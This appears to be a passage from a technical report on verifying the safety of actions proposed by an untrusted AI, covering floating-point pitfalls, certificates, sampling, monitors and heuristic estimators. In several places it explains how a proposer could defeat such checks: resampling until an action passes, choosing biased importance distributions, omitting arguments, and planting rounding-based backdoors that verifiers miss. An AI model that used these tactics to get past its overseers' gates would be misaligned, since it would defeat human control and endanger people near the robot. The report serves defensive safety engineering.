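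The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. If each input has four numbers (K = 4) and each number can take 64 values, that requires about 16.8 million runs, and each number added to the input multiplies the total by 64. If the network works by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output, a program could instead compare the attention given to the two numbers in each of 4,096 pairs, and check separately that the copying works. Together, these checks would cover all 16.8 million inputs.

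A proof that skips details must allow for the worst case in each of them, so shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network's mechanism makes this trade-off less severe. They wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and the proofs that used more were more efficient. The bound was loose when an explanation didn't match the network well, so they suggest grading explanations by how tight the bound is. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

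The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Trained weights never match an explanation exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof therefore has to cover the worst case, in which every difference shifts the answer in the wrong direction, and these worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next. This is likely to get worse in deeper networks. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead, but such an estimate would no longer be a proof.

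Researchers have since used the method more to judge explanations than to certify safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is, and cites further work on it from 2024 and 2025. Using it in a gate is difficult because someone must first understand the network. An untrusted AI could supply the explanation, since a wrong one would only weaken the bound, but nobody has shown that this works for a large model.

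### Training networks to be easy to verify

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program runs bound propagation during training and penalises the network when the bounds are loose. Simple bounds are then nearly good enough for the trained network, so verification requires less splitting.

This lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers of this kind to VNN-COMP 2026, and the table shows four of them. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no small change to the image can alter the label. The size of the change is expressed as a fraction of each pixel's full brightness range.

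| Images | Size of change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so protection against the smaller change lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and protection against the larger one by nearly 40. The wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one but has lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Kaulen regards this as a major bottleneck, since better training helps little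 if nobody can finish the proofs. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems chosen to cover a range of difficulty.

How much the loss matters depends on what the network is for. A certificate network is used only for the proof, so if training makes it simpler, the only loss is a looser bound on the risk. The cersyve problems include certificates from before and after fine-tuning, and six of the 12 were valid, presumably the fine-tuned ones. A controller that is easy to verify may drive the robot less well. The same training could make a world model's predictions less accurate, so the gate's proof would be easier but would apply to a model that matches the real warehouse less closely.

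## Rounding errors and trust in numerical solvers

The programs that find safety certificates usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The most common format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. A probability bound is an inequality between numbers, so a change in the sixteenth digit can make a true bound false. Rounding doesn't affect a proof assistant's kernel.

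### How rounding changes an inequality

In double precision, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so a computer normally rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of a sum can therefore change its result. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, but subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1.

A program that uses double-precision floating-point arithmetic would accept the false claim that 2⁵³ + 1 ≤ 2⁵³. It would also reject the true claim that 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3, because it computes the left side as 0.30000000000000004.

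Rounding can also make a computer accept an invalid certificate. The delivery robot's exact risk on the short route is 1/46, or 0.021739…, and a bound x is valid if 0.02 + 0.08x ≤ x. Suppose the gate's computer keeps only three significant digits and the certificate gives x = 0.0217. The computer multiplies 0.08 by 0.0217, rounds the result to 0.00174, adds 0.02 and rounds again to get 0.0217. The two sides are equal, so the certificate passes. But the exact left side is 0.021736, which is greater than 0.0217, and the certified bound is below the true risk.

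If the computer rounds every result up instead, the left side becomes 0.0218 and the certificate fails. A certificate with x = 0.0218 passes. Rounding in the safe direction therefore gives a slightly looser bound, 2.18%, that is still correct.

An error in the fifth decimal place rarely matters by itself. But errors can grow in a long calculation, and an untrusted proposer can look for cases where they do.

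### Invalid certificates for Markov decision processes

Storm's interval iteration applies the Bellman operator B repeatedly, and in exact arithmetic every list it produces would be a valid certificate. In *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), the conference version of their paper, Chatterjee and colleagues counted how often this holds in floating point, using exact fractions to check each certificate on 447 problems.

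| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interval iteration | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 303 | 77 | 67 |
| Smoothing, γ = 0.9 | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Smoothing, γ = 0.95 | 335 | 33 | 79 |
| Safe rounding and smoothing, γ = 0.05 | 338 | 44 | 65 |
| Safe rounding and smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 342 | 38 | 67 |
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |

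Standard interval iteration produced more invalid certificates than valid ones. Missing the inequality by one digit at one state makes a certificate invalid, so the answers weren't necessarily far off. Each certificate also had to prove a lower bound, which a gate that limits risk doesn't need.

Rounding can make an exact checker reject a certificate. Suppose a model has one random step, which leads from state s to harm with probability 1/3. The double-precision number nearest to 1/3 is slightly less than 1/3, so the certificate's upper bound on the probability of harm is too low, and the checker rejects the certificate.

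Safe rounding means rounding up when calculating an upper bound and down when calculating a lower one. It doesn't help in this example, because Storm converts the model's probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers before the iteration starts. This may be one reason 147 certificates were still invalid.

Smoothing moves only part of the way at each step. It replaces B with

B_γ(x) = γx + (1 − γ)B(x),

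where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Any list that passes the test for B_γ also passes for B. If γx + (1 − γ)B(x) ≤ x, then subtracting γx and dividing by 1 − γ gives B(x) ≤ x.

In the example, the upper bound starts at 1, and standard iteration drops it straight to the rounded value of 1/3. Smoothing with γ = 0.9 removes only a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so the bound stays above 1/3 by much more than a rounding error. But the bound then takes 128 steps to come within a millionth of 1/3. In the tests, smoothing with γ = 0.9 raised the number of problems without a result from 51 to 72. Chatterjee et al. considered safe rounding with γ = 0.05 the best of the floating-point methods overall. With that method, producing a certificate typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long as solving the problem without one.

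None of these errors can make an exact checker accept an unsafe action. Any list with B(x) ≤ x bounds the risk, even if it came from a faulty solver or a guess. Each floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2, so the checker can convert it to a fraction exactly. It then tests the inequality with the model's exact probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error in model checkers: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in outside software such as linear-programming solvers. An exact checker prevents all four from letting an unsafe action through the gate, although they may still make the gate block safe actions.

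The exact check also takes fairly little computation here. Checking each inequality takes one short sum of numbers from the certificate, and the checker never uses the result in the next sum, so the fractions don't get longer from one state to the next.

### From an approximate matrix to an exact sum of squares

Certificates for polynomial models are harder to repair. The semidefinite solver that searches for a Gram matrix Q works in floating point. It stops when the coefficients of zᵀQz are close enough to those of the polynomial p, typically within about 10⁻⁸, so the resulting proof is about a polynomial slightly different from p.

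Sometimes the result is badly wrong. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, a set of slides, gives the example of a short program that starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeatedly replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and x₂ with −x₁x₂. A solver was supposed to find a polynomial that never goes below zero while the program runs, and it returned

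1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

without any warning. If the program starts with both variables at 1.06, the value of this polynomial is about −2.4 after three rounds.

Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, turn the solver's matrix into an exact proof in three steps:

1. Round every entry to a nearby fraction.
2. Compare the coefficients of zᵀQz with those of p, and divide each error equally among the entries that contribute to it.
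3. Test by exact elimination whether the corrected matrix is positive semidefinite.

One of their examples is p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴, with z = (x², xy, y²). The matrix has the form

| | x² | xy | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 1 | a |
| xy | 1 | b | 0 |
| y² | a | 0 | 5 |

and the coefficient of x²y² requires 2a + b = −1. Suppose that after step 1, a is −1.98 and b is 3.01. Then 2a + b is −0.95, which is 0.05 too high. Three entries contribute to it, so step 2 subtracts 1/60 from each, which gives a = −599/300 and b = 449/150. Now 2a + b is exactly −1. In step 3, the pivots are

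2, 187/75 and 175,498,351/67,320,000.

All three pivots are positive, so p is never negative. Exact elimination can be slow because the fractions grow. The matrix started with three-digit numerators and denominators, and after two rounds of elimination those in the last pivot have eight or nine digits. A matrix with hundreds of rows needs hundreds of rounds, so its fractions can become much longer.

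Peyrl and Parrilo also prove when the method is sure to work. Let ε be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, which measures how far it is from failing to be positive semidefinite. Let δ be its distance from the nearest matrix that reproduces p exactly, and let τ be the distance that rounding moves it. The corrected matrix is positive semidefinite if

τ² + δ² ≤ ε².

The two errors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras they move the matrix by at most √(δ² + τ²), and no eigenvalue can fall by more than that. In the example ε is about 0.65, well above this bound. Rounding to more digits reduces τ, and a more precise solver reduces δ.

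The same steps are still in use. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) describes turning a numerical solution for x₁x₂…x₈ + 11/1000 into a counterexample to a conjecture of Etienne de Klerk and Monique Laurent. The final certificate contains four matrices of fractions, and a script checks it exactly. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) used a similar method to recover exact certificates for safety claims.

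### Inequalities with no slack

The method can fail if p is never negative but equals zero at some point x. At that point zᵀQz = 0, so ε is 0 for every Gram matrix Q and the guarantee allows no rounding error.

Rounding can break a proof that (x² − 2)² = x⁴ − 4x² + 4 is never negative. The proof is a positive semidefinite matrix Q for which zᵀQz equals the polynomial, with z = (1, x, x²). Let a be the entry in the top right and bottom left corners of Q, and b the one in the middle. The coefficient of x² requires 2a + b = −4. Since b can't be negative, a is at most −2. Q is positive semidefinite only if a² ≤ 4, so a must be exactly −2. If rounding leaves a at −1.9999999, satisfying the equation makes b negative, and the proof fails. Rounding to the nearest whole number would succeed. Peyrl and Parrilo report that coarse rounding worked in many such examples, but it isn't reliable enough for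 a gate to depend on.

Safety problems often have this form. If a robot can stand still at its dock, V doesn't fall there, so the polynomial for the drop in V is zero at that point. Monniaux (2009) shows in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* that turning systems of polynomial inequalities into semidefinite problems generally produces problems of this kind, which numerical methods have trouble solving.

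Someone who knows where p is zero can add that fact as an equation, which leaves a smaller matrix that may have room for rounding. It is often easier to leave slack from the start, for example by excluding the dock from the region or proving a slightly weaker bound. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes methods that set aside a small sum of squares before calling the solver and later use it to absorb the errors.

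For some problems, every solution matrix contains irrational numbers, so none can be written exactly using only fractions. *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) proposes a method for these cases that builds a system of polynomial equations from the approximate solution. Writing down an irrational solution exactly can be impractical. Peyrl and Parrilo cite a typical semidefinite problem with a 20 × 20 matrix and 105 constraints, where the exact optimum is the root of a polynomial of degree about 1.67 × 10⁴¹.

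### A floating-point check with a proved error bound

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017) get a proof without fractions. They keep the solver's matrix as it is and prove that an exact one must exist nearby. In *ValidSDP* (2023), they call the usual exact check "simple but costly".

Their program first confirms that z contains the right products of variables to produce every term of p. It then finds δ, the largest difference between a coefficient of p and the matching one of zᵀQz. Some matrix Q + E reproduces p exactly, and no entry of E is larger than δ. If Q has s rows, E can lower its eigenvalues by at most sδ. The program therefore only has to show that Q is still positive semidefinite after it subtracts sδ from each diagonal entry.

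To show this, the program uses Cholesky decomposition, which tries to write a matrix M as RᵀR. If it succeeds, M is positive semidefinite. If M has a negative eigenvalue, the method fails because it would have to take the square root of a negative number. In floating point, success alone isn't a proof because of rounding errors, but Siegfried Rump proved in 2006 that subtracting a further small number c from the diagonal compensates for all of them. If the floating-point calculation succeeds on the reduced matrix, the original matrix is positive definite.

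For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries around 1, c is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The allowance for the solver's errors, sδ, is about 10⁻⁵, so allowing for the checker's own rounding makes almost no difference. The check takes about s³ operations on fixed-length numbers. Martin-Dorel and Roux proved the method correct in Rocq (then called Coq) and proved inequalities that other tools could not prove.

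This check can usually prove p < q only if the gap is larger than some small positive number, whereas a check using exact fractions can sometimes prove an inequality with no gap. Badly conditioned problems can also cause failures, which Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2018) discuss in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*.

### Linear and integer programs

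A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. Suppose we want an upper bound on x + y, where x and y are at least 0, 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 4. Multiplying each of the last two inequalities by 1/3 and adding them gives x + y ≤ 8/3. The two weights of 1/3 are a dual solution and a complete certificate for the bound, like the Farkas weights for MDPs.

If a solver returns 0.333 instead of 1/3, the sum is 0.999(x + y) ≤ 2.664, which isn't quite a bound on x + y. But neither variable can be more than 2, so the missing 0.001(x + y) is at most 0.004, and x + y is at most 2.668. A checker can often repair approximate weights this way if it has a limit for each variable.

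Exact weights give the best bound but may be very long. The exact solution of 100 equations in 100 unknowns consists of fractions whose numerators and denominators are determinants. Even if every number in the equations has one digit, the standard limit on the size of a determinant allows each numerator and denominator up to 196 digits. The checker only has to multiply and add these fractions, without solving the equations again, so its running time depends on the number of coefficients and the length of the fractions.

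Many problems also require whole numbers, such as a number of boxes. If x and y are whole, x + y ≤ 8/3 implies x + y ≤ 2. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a certificate format for such problems called VIPR. According to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), a VIPR certificate uses only three kinds of step:

- adding inequalities together with weights
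- splitting into cases, such as x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 2, and keeping what holds in both
- rounding down the limit when all the variables and coefficients are whole numbers

Each derived line also includes its reason, the data it uses and the assumptions it depends on, so a checker can work straight down the list. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) formally defines this structure. Checking each line takes a modest amount of time unless the fractions are long, but the list can be huge because solvers for integer problems use branch and bound.

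The solver is too large and complicated to verify, according to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, so a certificate for each answer is a more realistic goal. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) describes a full chain of tools. The first tool builds the problem with exact fractions, so that no rounding error enters before the solver starts. The solver, an exact version of SCIP, mixes floating-point and exact arithmetic and calls a fully exact linear-programming solver as rarely as possible. VIPR then confirms that the answer is right for the problem written in the certificate file, but not that this problem is the one the user meant.

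*Verifying Integer Programming Results* suggests that safe rounding might allow valid certificates made entirely of floating-point numbers, which would be smaller and faster to check.

### Neural network verifiers that miss violations

A bug in a neural network verifier may go unnoticed when no verifier can find a violation, because nobody knows whether there is one. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to contain violations that the usual search methods miss, and it exposed bugs in leading verifiers. Every problem from the benchmark in the 2025 verification competition had a violation, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any report that a claim holds for one of these problems as a likely bug. The 2026 competition used the benchmark again, and Ladner and colleagues note that its networks contain only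 standard operations that most verifiers support.

Rounding can also cause wrong answers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network can fail after a verifier has declared it safe, if it runs at a different numerical precision from the verifier. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks that cause numerical errors in a verifier's integer-programming solver, so that the verifier misses a hidden backdoor.

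Szász and colleagues found a deeper problem that remains even if the verifier makes no errors. Verifiers prove claims about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network that runs on a robot uses floating point, and the two can behave completely differently.

Researchers took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a unit that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits. They connected the unit so that a 0 changes the network's answers. The altered network got 98.11% of test images right in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

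Other versions behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added, which varies with the hardware, the software and even the number of images processed together. When run with the PyTorch library on a graphics card, one of these networks got 0.11% of images right processing them one at a time and 98.11% right processing them ten at a time.

The hardest version of the backdoor adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, which gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight setups that Szász and colleagues tried triggered this version, but a different setup might.

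All ten tested configurations of eight verifiers detected the easiest of the three order-based backdoors, and four detected the next. None detected the hardest one or the backdoor based on precision. All the verifiers were supposed to be sound, and their answers may have been right for the network computed with exact real numbers.

An exact checker can't fix this, because it would check the same idealised network. To cover the real network, the verifier needs its precision, rounding rules and order of addition. If these are fixed, bound propagation that follows the same order gives correct bounds. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, since it lets engineers limit the rounding error.

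For a gate, this matters most for the controller, because it runs on the robot and an untrusted proposer who supplies it could hide a backdoor of this kind. The claim therefore has to include the arithmetic of the robot's computer. A certificate network V never runs on the robot, so the exact version is the right one to check.

The table compares what a gate relies on in each case, apart from the model and the specification. The exact checker for neural networks is the one Desmartin and colleagues wrote in Imandra.

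| Case | Checker | Rounding mode | Solver | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, safe rounding only | None | Trusted | Trusted | Floating-point arithmetic |
| MDP with a certificate | Exact and verified | Not trusted | Not trusted | Whole-number arithmetic |
| Sum of squares in fractions | Exact | Not trusted | Not trusted | Whole-number arithmetic |
| Sum of squares, floating-point Cholesky | Verified in Rocq | Trusted if the processor does the rounding | Not trusted | Floating-point arithmetic, unless Rocq simulates it |
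| Integer program with VIPR | Exact | Not trusted | Not trusted | Whole-number arithmetic |
| Neural network with a proof tree | Exact and verified | Trusted when the controller runs | Not trusted | Whole-number arithmetic for the proof, and the controller's precision and order of addition |
| Neural network, no certificate | None | Trusted | Trusted | Floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the controller |

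## Sampling as a substitute for proof

When no certificate is short enough to check, a gate can simulate the proposed action in the world model many times and count the runs that end in harm. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed this approach, now called statistical model checking, in 2002. It needs no function of the state and no inequality that holds everywhere, and it works for any model a computer can run, including one made of neural networks. The count gives an upper bound on the risk of harm at a stated confidence level.

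### How many runs are enough

Suppose the limit on the risk is p and the true risk is higher. Each run then avoids harm with probability less than 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them avoid harm is less than

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

Let α be the largest acceptable chance of passing an action that is too risky. The right side is at most α when

n ≥ ln(1/α)/p.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. The last column of the table assumes that each run takes a millisecond.

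| Limit on the risk | Runs needed, all without harm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 231 | 0.2 seconds |
| One in a thousand | 4,606 | 5 seconds |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 53 days |

Extra confidence is cheap, since going from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of runs. Lower limits on the risk are expensive.

The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula. Adding a door to the warehouse slows each run slightly, whereas it doubles the work for a checker that visits every state. But a run of 10,000 steps takes 100 times as long as a run of 100 steps. If the system can run forever, the simulation covers only the steps it includes, while a supermartingale certificate can cover unlimited time.

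A gate that allows no failures in its test runs will also block many safe actions. The delivery robot's risk on the long route is 1/951, far below a limit of 2%, yet 231 runs would include at least one slide into the zone more than a fifth of the time. If the gate makes 332 runs and allows one slide, it still has 99% confidence and blocks this plan only about 5% of the time. The rule has to be chosen before the results are known.

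Sampling takes far more runs when the risk is close to the limit. The plan that tries the short route once and then switches to the long one has a risk of 2.01%. Distinguishing this from 2.1%, with a 1% chance of error in either direction, takes about 520,000 runs, while the exact check takes one line of arithmetic.

A certificate can cover every plan, but a simulation needs a specific plan because it must run one action at each step. If the model gives only a range for a probability, such as 0.01 to 0.03, the simulation also needs a specific value from that range. The results apply only to the chosen actions and values, so they may miss the worst case.

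### Why a clean record is not a certificate

The 1% error rate is the chance that an action passes if it is too risky, not the chance that an action is too risky if it has passed. If a proposer offers only dangerous actions, every action that passes is dangerous.

A proposer that runs the simulations itself can also repeat them until the action passes. An action just over the limit has about a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts with new random numbers. If the proposer knows the random numbers in advance, it can search for an action that happens to avoid harm in those runs. The confidence level is therefore valid only if the proposer fixes the action, and any controller it uses, before anyone draws the random numbers.

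People who don't trust the sampler have to repeat its work. A record of 4.6 million runs might hide a single harmful one, and rerunning 1% of them would have only a 1% chance of finding it. The public source of random numbers in Dalrymple's plan for ARIA would stop a proposer from choosing favourable numbers, but someone would still have to confirm what happened in each run. A cryptographic proof that the computer ran the simulation correctly could shorten this step, but producing it would take the sampler much more work.

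### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling is nearly useless for estimating very small risks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling avoids this by simulating an altered model in which harm is common. It then weights each harmful run by the run's probability in the true model divided by its probability in the altered one.

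In the packet program, for example, a failure takes ten losses in a row, each with probability 0.001, so the risk for a single packet is 10⁻³⁰. Suppose the altered model raises the probability of each loss to 1/2. Ten losses in a row then happen about once in 1,024 runs, and each such run has weight

(0.001/0.5)¹⁰ = 1,024 × 10⁻³⁰.

The average weight over all runs is therefore 10⁻³⁰, which is the true risk. A million runs would include almost 1,000 failures and typically give an estimate within about 3% of that risk. Without the alteration, it would take about 10³⁰ runs to see one failure.

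The method can badly underestimate the risk if the altered model makes some kind of harm rarer. Suppose the program also has a bug that causes a failure once in a million runs, and the altered model makes that failure a thousand times less likely. A million altered runs would almost certainly miss it. The estimate would still be about 10⁻³⁰, and nothing in the results would look suspicious. An untrusted proposer that chose the altered model could cause this deliberately.

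To prevent this, the checker can require a limit w on the weight of every harmful run. The true risk is then at most w times the probability of harm in the altered model, and ordinary sampling can bound that probability. In the example, the bug raises w to 1,000, so the bound on the risk is close to 1, which is correct but useless. But w has to cover every harmful run, including kinds of harm that nobody has seen, so someone has to prove that the limit holds.

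According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, importance sampling gave the best estimates of rare outputs in tests on language models, while methods that analysed the networks' internals did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

### Testing a certificate on samples

Sampling can also replace the check on a certificate. In *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a neural network as a certificate on past trajectories of a system, then bound how likely it is to fail on a new trajectory. Abate explains that they drop the solver that would normally check the certificate at every state. They use the same trajectories for training and for the guarantee, so the method needs no model of the system and should work on larger systems.

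Guarantees of this kind are called probably approximately correct (PAC). With confidence 1 − α, the certificate fails on at most a fraction ε of new trajectories.

Using the training data twice takes care, because training selects a network that fits those data. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If training chooses among M possible networks, the chance that any network with a failure rate above ε fits all n trajectories is at most M · e^(−εn). The number of trajectories must therefore satisfy

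n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/α))/ε.

A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so it would need about 2.2 million training trajectories for ε = 1% and 99% confidence. With new trajectories collected after training, 461 are enough. Sharper methods need far fewer than 2.2 million because they count how many training trajectories the final certificate depends on.

A certificate that has only passed such a test guarantees much less than one that has been proved. A supermartingale certificate that holds at every state can prove, from its value at the starting point, that the risk is at most one in a million. If it has only been tested on 461 trajectories, it may fail on 1% of new ones, and all of those might end in harm. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take millions of trajectories, just as it would without a certificate. The main advantage of testing is that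 the trajectories can come from the real robot, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the world model, though it does assume that conditions stay the same.

### Betting against a certificate

Even a certificate with a complete proof may fail in use, because the real floor may be more slippery than the one in the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors a running system and raises an alarm if there is enough evidence that the certificate's condition no longer holds.

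A single step can't settle this, since the certificate V only has to fall, or avoid rising, on average. The monitor therefore makes a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step. After the step, it calculates a score

W = (change in V − allowed average change)/B,

where B is large enough that W can't be below −1. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. As long as the condition holds, the average of W is at most 0, so no way of choosing the stakes can make the wealth rise on average. The wealth is then itself a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. Giacobbe and colleagues use δ = 0.05, so the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. The 5% limit on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs.

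In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 back with probability 1/4. V is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. But the robot slips more often on a hill that lies between 7 and 3 units from the target and is steepest in the middle. With B = 0.02, a step forward scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4.

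Suppose the stake is always 1/2. A step forward multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375. On flat ground the average factor is

0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 1.375 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the chance of slipping rises to 3/4, the average factor is 1.25, and the wealth typically grows from 1 to 20 in about 15 steps.

A constant stake of 1/2 would still be a poor choice. In a fair game the average wealth stays at 1, but only because of rare lucky runs. In a typical run it shrinks by about 2% per step, so by the time the robot reaches the hill, after about 600 steps, the wealth would typically be about four millionths. The monitor instead bases its stakes on past scores and bets nothing when they show no sign of a violation. It also keeps part of its wealth in reserve to open new accounts later. None of this affects the limit on false alarms.

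Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of using past scores: counting them all equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring those from states near the current one. On the hill, the median delay before an alarm was between 441 and 670 observations, depending on the settings. The robot would take about 800 steps to cross the hill at its normal speed.

They also changed the behaviour of three control systems after certification: a heated building, a set of tanks, and a system with a standard linear controller. The table gives the number of alarms in 50 runs. Where at least half the runs produced an alarm, it also gives the median delay in brackets, measured in observations.

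| Change | Observations where the condition fails | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
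| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Favouring nearby states helps most when the condition fails only in some places, because good scores elsewhere no longer hide the bad ones. Over all 18 settings of these systems, this version raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, versus less than 30% for each of the others. On neural certificates like those Badings and colleagues trained, the rate was 43.1%, versus about 11% for the others.

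Silence from the monitor doesn't prove that the certificate is valid. When the linear controller was 5% weaker, the condition failed at every observation, yet each version missed more than half of the runs. Small violations take a long time to show up against random variation. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that if the average score is at least ε at every step and no score is above 1, an account with wealth ρ and a constant stake of ε/2 will trigger the alarm within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

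N ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ)).

With ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is about 6,100 steps for ε = 0.1 and 608,000 for ε = 0.01. The monitor also collects no evidence about states the system never visits. The delivery robot could slide into the forbidden zone on its first crossing, long before any alarm. A gate can withdraw a certificate from later actions after an alarm, but allowing the first one requires some other justification.

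### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is working on a third option between proof and sampling. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, compare a proof checker with what they call a heuristic estimator. A proof checker remains undecided until it receives a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments about it, and would always return a best guess at the statement's probability. Until an argument shows how two quantities X and Y are related, it would treat them as independent and use

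E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

Suppose harm requires both a wet floor, which has probability 30%, and an open door, which has probability 10%. The default estimate of the risk assumes the two are independent and is 3%. Then someone points out that rain blows in through the door, so the floor is always wet when the door is open. The estimate rises to 10%. A gate with a limit of 5% would have allowed the action based on the first estimate.

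Christiano and colleagues give a similar example from number theory. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Known corrections raise this by only about 30%. But the same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. One number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the estimator's probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate.

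This is a serious problem for a gate, because a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, but an estimate depends on the arguments supplied so far. A dishonest proposer could supply only the arguments that lower the estimated risk and leave out the rain. Asking for more arguments may not fix this, because Christiano and colleagues expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse. They also list six properties a good estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

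The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for any type of network, some method that is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling in the same time. The method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the risk, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about 3 million runs in total.

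The ban on extrapolating can produce odd answers. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, the available argument predicts no harm, and the first 100 inputs tested are all harmful. Sampling would put the risk near 100%, but ARC's method would put it at 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, until an explanation of the failures was supplied.

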